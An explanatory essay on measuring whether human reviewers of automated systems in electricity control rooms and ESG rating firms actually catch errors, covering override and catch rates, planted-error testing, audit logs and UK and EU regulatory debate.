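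People are reluctant to stop a system when the only option is to shut it down completely, so smaller steps help. An engineer might block one action, exclude one district, freeze the program's settings or take one region back under manual control. Each step should work even if the program has crashed or is sending faulty commands. For example, a stop button should trigger a separate switch that blocks the program's commands, rather than rely on the program to shut itself down.

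On an ESG desk, stopping the software should also stop its scores from reaching clients, because a fund may act on a wrong rating within hours. The last rating that an analyst confirmed can stay in place, with its date and a notice that the firm is reviewing it. This works for a few days if little has changed at the company, but after a chemical spill, for example, the old rating may be more misleading than the suspended one. The firm therefore needs analysts who can rate the most urgent companies by hand. If it has only three of them for 1,000 companies, it should decide in advance which companies to rate first.

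## Testing whether oversight works

A rating firm with a careful fallback plan may still not know whether its analysts would notice that the software had gone wrong. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input published in June, asked how energy companies show that their AI systems are safe, fair and effective in practice. The consultancy Frontier Economics argues in its *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026) that having human review is not evidence that the review works, and that companies should test what the reviewer changes.

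### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer replaces or cancels. It depends on the system's error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the share of correct outputs falsely overridden *f*:

override rate = *c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*).

A company that knows only the left-hand side can't work out the three unknowns on the right. In an invented example, three control rooms each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 10.

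| Control room | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | False overrides | Catch rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 2 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 50 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 20 |

The override rate would be 1% in all three rooms, although the engineer in room A removes most of the errors and the one in room C doubles them. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 3% to 1%, the supplier may have fixed the program, or the engineer may have stopped reading the recommendations.

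The override rate also leaves out cases in which a reviewer checks an output carefully and rightly lets it stand. Baum and Laux think these cases make up much of effective oversight, even though the output is the same as if nobody had looked. They count as oversight because the reviewer would have stopped a defective output. The most direct way to test this is to give her a defective output and see whether she stops it.

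### Better measures

The catch rate and the false override rate together distinguish an accurate system from an inattentive reviewer. But the catch rate is hard to measure in live operation, because the number of missed errors is unknown. Suppose an analyst corrects 40 errors in a month and accepts 10,000 figures. A senior colleague rechecks 200 of the accepted figures at random and finds 2 wrong. This suggests that the analyst missed about 100 errors and caught 29% of the total. However, finding 2 errors in 200 is consistent with a true error rate of about 0.1% to 3.6% among the accepted figures, so the analyst's catch rate could be between 10% and 77%. Random rechecks are still useful for finding kinds of error that nobody expected.

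The time an engineer spends on each case is easy to record. If a screen takes 20 seconds to read and she approves the decision in three, she hasn't read the screen. A long time is weaker evidence that she has read it, because she may have been on the phone. Comparing her times across cases is more informative. If she spends six seconds on both a routine adjustment and an unusual instruction during a storm, she probably isn't distinguishing between them.

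Finally, the company can compare outcomes with and without review if it saves the program's original output. This is simple for forecasts. If the program predicts demand of 32 gigawatts, the engineer raises the figure to 33 and the real demand is 32.8, her change has reduced the error from 0.8 to 0.2 gigawatts. For a rejected instruction to a power station, someone has to replay the situation in a simulator to estimate what would have happened. A firm shouldn't skip review of decisions that could cut off a hospital's power, but for minor ESG figures it could skip review of a random half and have a senior analyst check both halves before publication.

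### Planted errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software then shows the screener whether she caught or missed the planted image. The airport gets a catch rate for each screener, and screeners get feedback that reviewers of automated systems often lack. The planted images also make threats appear more often, which helps because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

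This method tests only how well screeners read images. Undercover testers who try to carry mock weapons through a checkpoint test the searches and procedures as well. In 2015, testers from the US Department of Homeland Security reportedly succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. An energy company likewise needs to know whether an engineer who detects an error can get it corrected in time.

In a grid simulator, the tester could replay a recorded day with the program's recommendations and alter a few of them. One might rely on a power station that is closed for repairs, and another might use an old list of protected addresses. The tester should also remove some warnings, because Skitka's students often missed events that their aid didn't flag. Before the session, someone has to write down the right response to each planted error and the deadline for it, since rejecting a dangerous instruction after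 the line has failed is too late. Some sessions should require the engineer to stop the program and run the fallback.

Testers will want to plant more errors than engineers see in normal work, but engineers who expect an error every few minutes will be unusually alert, so the test will probably overstate their catch rate. Spreading the errors over ordinary training sessions throughout the year would reduce this problem.

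An ESG firm can test its analysts with copies of real records. It might take 500 figures that two senior analysts have checked against company reports and alter 60 of them. Some would have the wrong units, and others would come from last year's column, belong to a subsidiary or present an estimate as a measurement. The analysts would review all 500 without knowing which were wrong. The 440 correct figures matter too, because without them an analyst could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

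Suppose the analysts catch 45 of the 60 errors and wrongly change 9 of the 440 correct figures. Their catch rate is 75%, their false override rate is about 2%, and the number of errors in the test falls from 60 to 24. The same rates could add errors to the real database, where a much smaller share of the figures is wrong. If 200 of 10,000 real figures are wrong, the analysts would correct 150 and introduce about 200 new errors, raising the total from 200 to about 250. The firm should therefore apply the measured rates to its real error rate before it judges the result.

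### Costs and safeguards

Most of the cost comes from establishing the right answers. If the analysts spend four minutes on each of the 500 figures, the review takes about 33 hours. If two senior analysts each need ten minutes to verify a figure beforehand, that adds another 167 hours. At £50 an hour, the test costs about £10,000. Skipping the verification would save money but make the results less reliable, because an analyst who corrected an error the testers had missed would be recorded as making a false override.

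A grid test is more expensive per error. Suppose three engineers and two trainers can work through four planted errors in a day at a total cost of £2,500. Sixty errors would then take 15 days and cost £37,500, and other engineers would have to cover the shifts. (These figures are also invented.)

An airport screener who misses a planted picture of a bomb lets nothing dangerous through, because the real bag doesn't contain one. But an engineer who accepts a planted recommendation in a live control room might cut off power to a real district. Grid tests should therefore run in a simulator, or on a screen with no connection to the equipment. ESG tests should run in a copy of the database that can't send scores to clients.

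If a firm does plant errors in its live review queue, it needs several protections:

- a hidden label on each planted record, and a separate check that refuses to publish any record with that label
- a person outside the test who knows where the errors are and can cancel it
- automatic restoration of the correct figure after the analyst decides, or after a time limit if she doesn't
- a count at the end of each day to confirm that every planted error has gone.

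Tests can also affect how people treat real problems. An engineer who suspects that an alarm is a test may respond slowly, and one who is busy with a planted error may miss a real one. Staff should know that tests happen and where they happen, so that nobody in the live control room has reason to dismiss an alarm as a test.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the analysts catch all 60 planted errors. They may still miss some errors in future, because even a fairly careless team can have a lucky run. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With 60 tests and a true miss rate of 5%, this is

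0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

so such a team would get a perfect score almost one time in twenty. The highest miss rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

A handy approximation is three divided by the number of tests.

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

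A single miss in 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%. If six analysts share the 60 errors equally, the result may be informative about the team, but each analyst's perfect score on ten errors is consistent with missing a quarter of such errors in general. The calculation also assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones, so a test with 60 misread units reveals very little about whether anyone would notice a missing document.

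Waiting for real cases would take far too long when the errors are rare and severe. In the earlier example of a program that makes 1,000 recommendations a day, one recommendation every 100 working days would have cut power to a hospital. A company would need 6,000 working days, or about 24 years, to collect 60 such cases, whereas a simulator can present 60 in 15 days. If the company's engineers caught half of the real cases, it would still have blacked out a hospital 30 times over those 24 years.

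A simulator includes only the dangers that someone thought of. Before the 2003 Northeast blackout, few testers would have combined a silent alarm failure with overgrown trees. It helps to replay past blackouts and to have people who didn't design the program write the scenarios. Several crews should take part, because 60 attempts by one crew show mainly how that crew performs.

### Checklists and experiments

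A company may also have to prove to someone else that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the overseer has learned about automation bias, received adequate training and has a stop button. An empirical test would measure whether overseers monitoring the system for a set period detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

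Checklists are inexpensive, but an organisation can tick every item and still have ineffective oversight. It is also hard to write a complete checklist, because there is always another detail that could matter, such as how long an overseer may work without a break. Empirical tests measure effectiveness directly, but they need people trained in psychology or user research, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for instance whether to do so after each software update or change of staff.

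Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with empirical testing, perhaps by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. This seems too lenient for high-stakes decisions, because the checklist may give a clear result that is wrong. The pilots in the engine-fire experiment would have passed a checklist item on knowing how to confirm a fire. The potential harm is a better reason to require a test than an unclear checklist result.

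Some requirements are difficult to test by either method. Fairness has several definitions that can't all be met at once, so overseers can't be marked against one agreed answer. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without testable standards, small companies won't know whether they comply, while almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. A company can defend whatever it did as the best possible option after the event, but this would be harder if it had set a pass mark before the test, such as at least 57 of 60 errors caught and no more than 1% false overrides.

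Other researchers are trying to make the requirements more concrete. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches them with verification methods, such as assessing whether operators can supervise a system and intervene, and confirming that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight. An auditor can check the organisation's definitions and records by reading them, but assessing operators should involve watching them try to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) provides a template for documenting an oversight arrangement and assessing whether it is coherent, effective and feasible. A completed template would show an auditor what to test, but the auditor would still have to measure the catch rate.

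European standards could eventually settle some of this. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If a standard required only a stop button and a training record, a system with nominal oversight could easily comply.

Langer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were preparing a trustworthiness framework, and that the international standard ISO/IEC 42105 was at the committee draft stage. No final European standard on human oversight appears to have come out by early October.

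### Records that let an auditor reconstruct a decision

Suppose an auditor wants to know why a load-shedding program cut off a care home. The log shows that at 19:02 the program recommended cutting off district 14 and that the engineer accepted 20 seconds later. If the log also shows that the program used an address list from March, that the home opened in June and that the engineer's screen didn't display the list's date, the main fault lies in the design. Without those details, the auditor might conclude that the engineer was careless.

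To distinguish these explanations, the auditor needs:

- the input data as they stood at the time, with their dates
- the version of the program, its settings and the limits on what it could do
- the recommendation, any alternatives and the program's stated confidence
- what the engineer's screen displayed and which further information she opened
- her decision, the time she made it and her reason, written then and not after the accident
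- the action that the equipment carried out, and what happened next
- any alarms, telephone calls and attempts to stop the program.

The clocks in these systems must agree, because a difference of 30 seconds could make it look as if the engineer had ignored a warning that hadn't reached her. The auditor also needs the results of earlier tests, to see whether managers already knew that engineers missed this kind of error. The AI Act's minimum of six months for keeping automatic logs may be too short if a complaint or court case begins a year later. Detailed logs also let a company monitor employees closely, so it should limit who can see them and for what purpose.

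A recent British case, which was not about AI, shows why regulators care about such records. After extreme heat in June 2026, whistleblowers made allegations about how NESO had operated the electricity system. Ofgem's *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat* stated that supplies had continued without disruption and that there had never been any concern about meeting demand. Ofgem still ordered NESO to analyse what its control room had decided and why, and to assess whether its records were sufficient to answer those questions.

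### Ofgem's call for input and industry's objections

Ofgem describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets criteria such as regulations, standards and an organisation's own values. Its examples of evidence include decision logs, stress tests, monitoring in use, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and independent audits. Ofgem's call covers the whole life of a system, from design to decommissioning. In it, Ofgem asks what proportionate assurance would look like, including for small organisations, and what role outside audits should play.

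The call creates no new duties. It closed on 12 August, and Ofgem plans to publish the outcome in autumn 2026 but appears not to have done so by early October. If the case for guidance is strong, a formal consultation will follow in early 2027.

Frontier Economics accepts that companies should produce evidence, but it opposes universal error rates and a new assurance regime before there is a demonstrated need. It counts lost benefits against a control. Unclear rules might lead companies to require human approval in every case or avoid useful applications. A service that gives tariff advice to people who would otherwise get none could do more good than harm even if it is occasionally wrong. Frontier Economics adds that average benefits don't excuse a breach of the rules, and that companies must examine whether the harm falls on a particular group.

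Oxera, another consultancy, wants an "additionality test", under which energy-sector rules would address only risks that general rules don't already cover. But it also wants to replace one-off audits with mandatory continuous monitoring and testing against messy, real-world data, and it prefers numerical limits to vague requirements such as "algorithmic fairness". Both consultancies want to avoid unnecessary rules, but they differ on how far the regulator should prescribe numbers and tests.

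Energy companies had made similar objections earlier. Energy UK's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2025) responded to an Ofgem consultation that preceded the 2026 call. The trade association supported Ofgem's decision to impose no new AI reporting, but some of its members found the draft guidance too prescriptive about how companies should organise themselves. For example, Energy UK objected to the expectation that every organisation would appoint an AI officer. It also wanted Ofgem to confirm that it would take no action where the risk to customers was low.

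These objections are reasonable for low-stakes software, such as a program that drafts meeting notes, where spending £37,500 to test oversight would be wasteful. They are much weaker when a single error could cost £1 million, because the test would pay for itself if it led to changes that prevented one such error. A company could base the amount of testing on the same stakes that determine its escalation rule, using full simulation for the most dangerous decisions and random rechecks for most of the rest.

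Companies could also share the cost of testing. Ofgem is setting up a test environment for AI. Its *AI technical sandbox consultation decision* (2026) describes a 12-month pilot, expected to start in late autumn, with one or more time-limited rounds of testing. If human operators took part alongside the software, several companies could learn from the same set of planted errors.

### Who should judge the results

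An engineer's manager and the supplier that sold the program both have a reason to report that oversight works. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in Britain and Ireland, argues in its response, *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input*, that internal audit should be a central source of independent assurance. Internal auditors know the company, report to its board, and can bring in technical specialists where necessary. The Chartered IIA warns Ofgem against treating outside auditors as the default. It also opposes uniform rules, which could overburden low-risk uses while leaving high-risk ones with too little scrutiny.

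The Chartered IIA naturally favours its own members, but internal auditors' access to the company is a practical advantage. Internal audit leaders from the energy sector told the institute that some companies are still trying to find out where they use AI, including tools inside suppliers' products and "shadow AI" that staff use outside the official process. An outside auditor who spends a week testing only the systems on the company's list would miss any that are not listed. Internal auditors are better placed to look for them, but they work for the company whose failures they may have to report.

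Experienced engineers or analysts who aren't taking the test should therefore decide the right answers, and internal audit should run the test and count the results. For decisions that could black out a city, an outside auditor should choose some of the planted errors and check the scoring. Regulators are better placed to compare companies. As Frontier Economics points out, a problem that seems minor at one company may be serious if many use the same model or supplier.

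Ofgem's response to the NESO allegations also combines internal and external scrutiny. NESO analyses the operational events and shares its findings with the regulator. A law firm separately investigates the allegations and gives its material first to a panel that includes an Ofgem director-general. A company testing its AI oversight could likewise send the results straight to its board's audit committee, before the managers responsible for the program can edit them.
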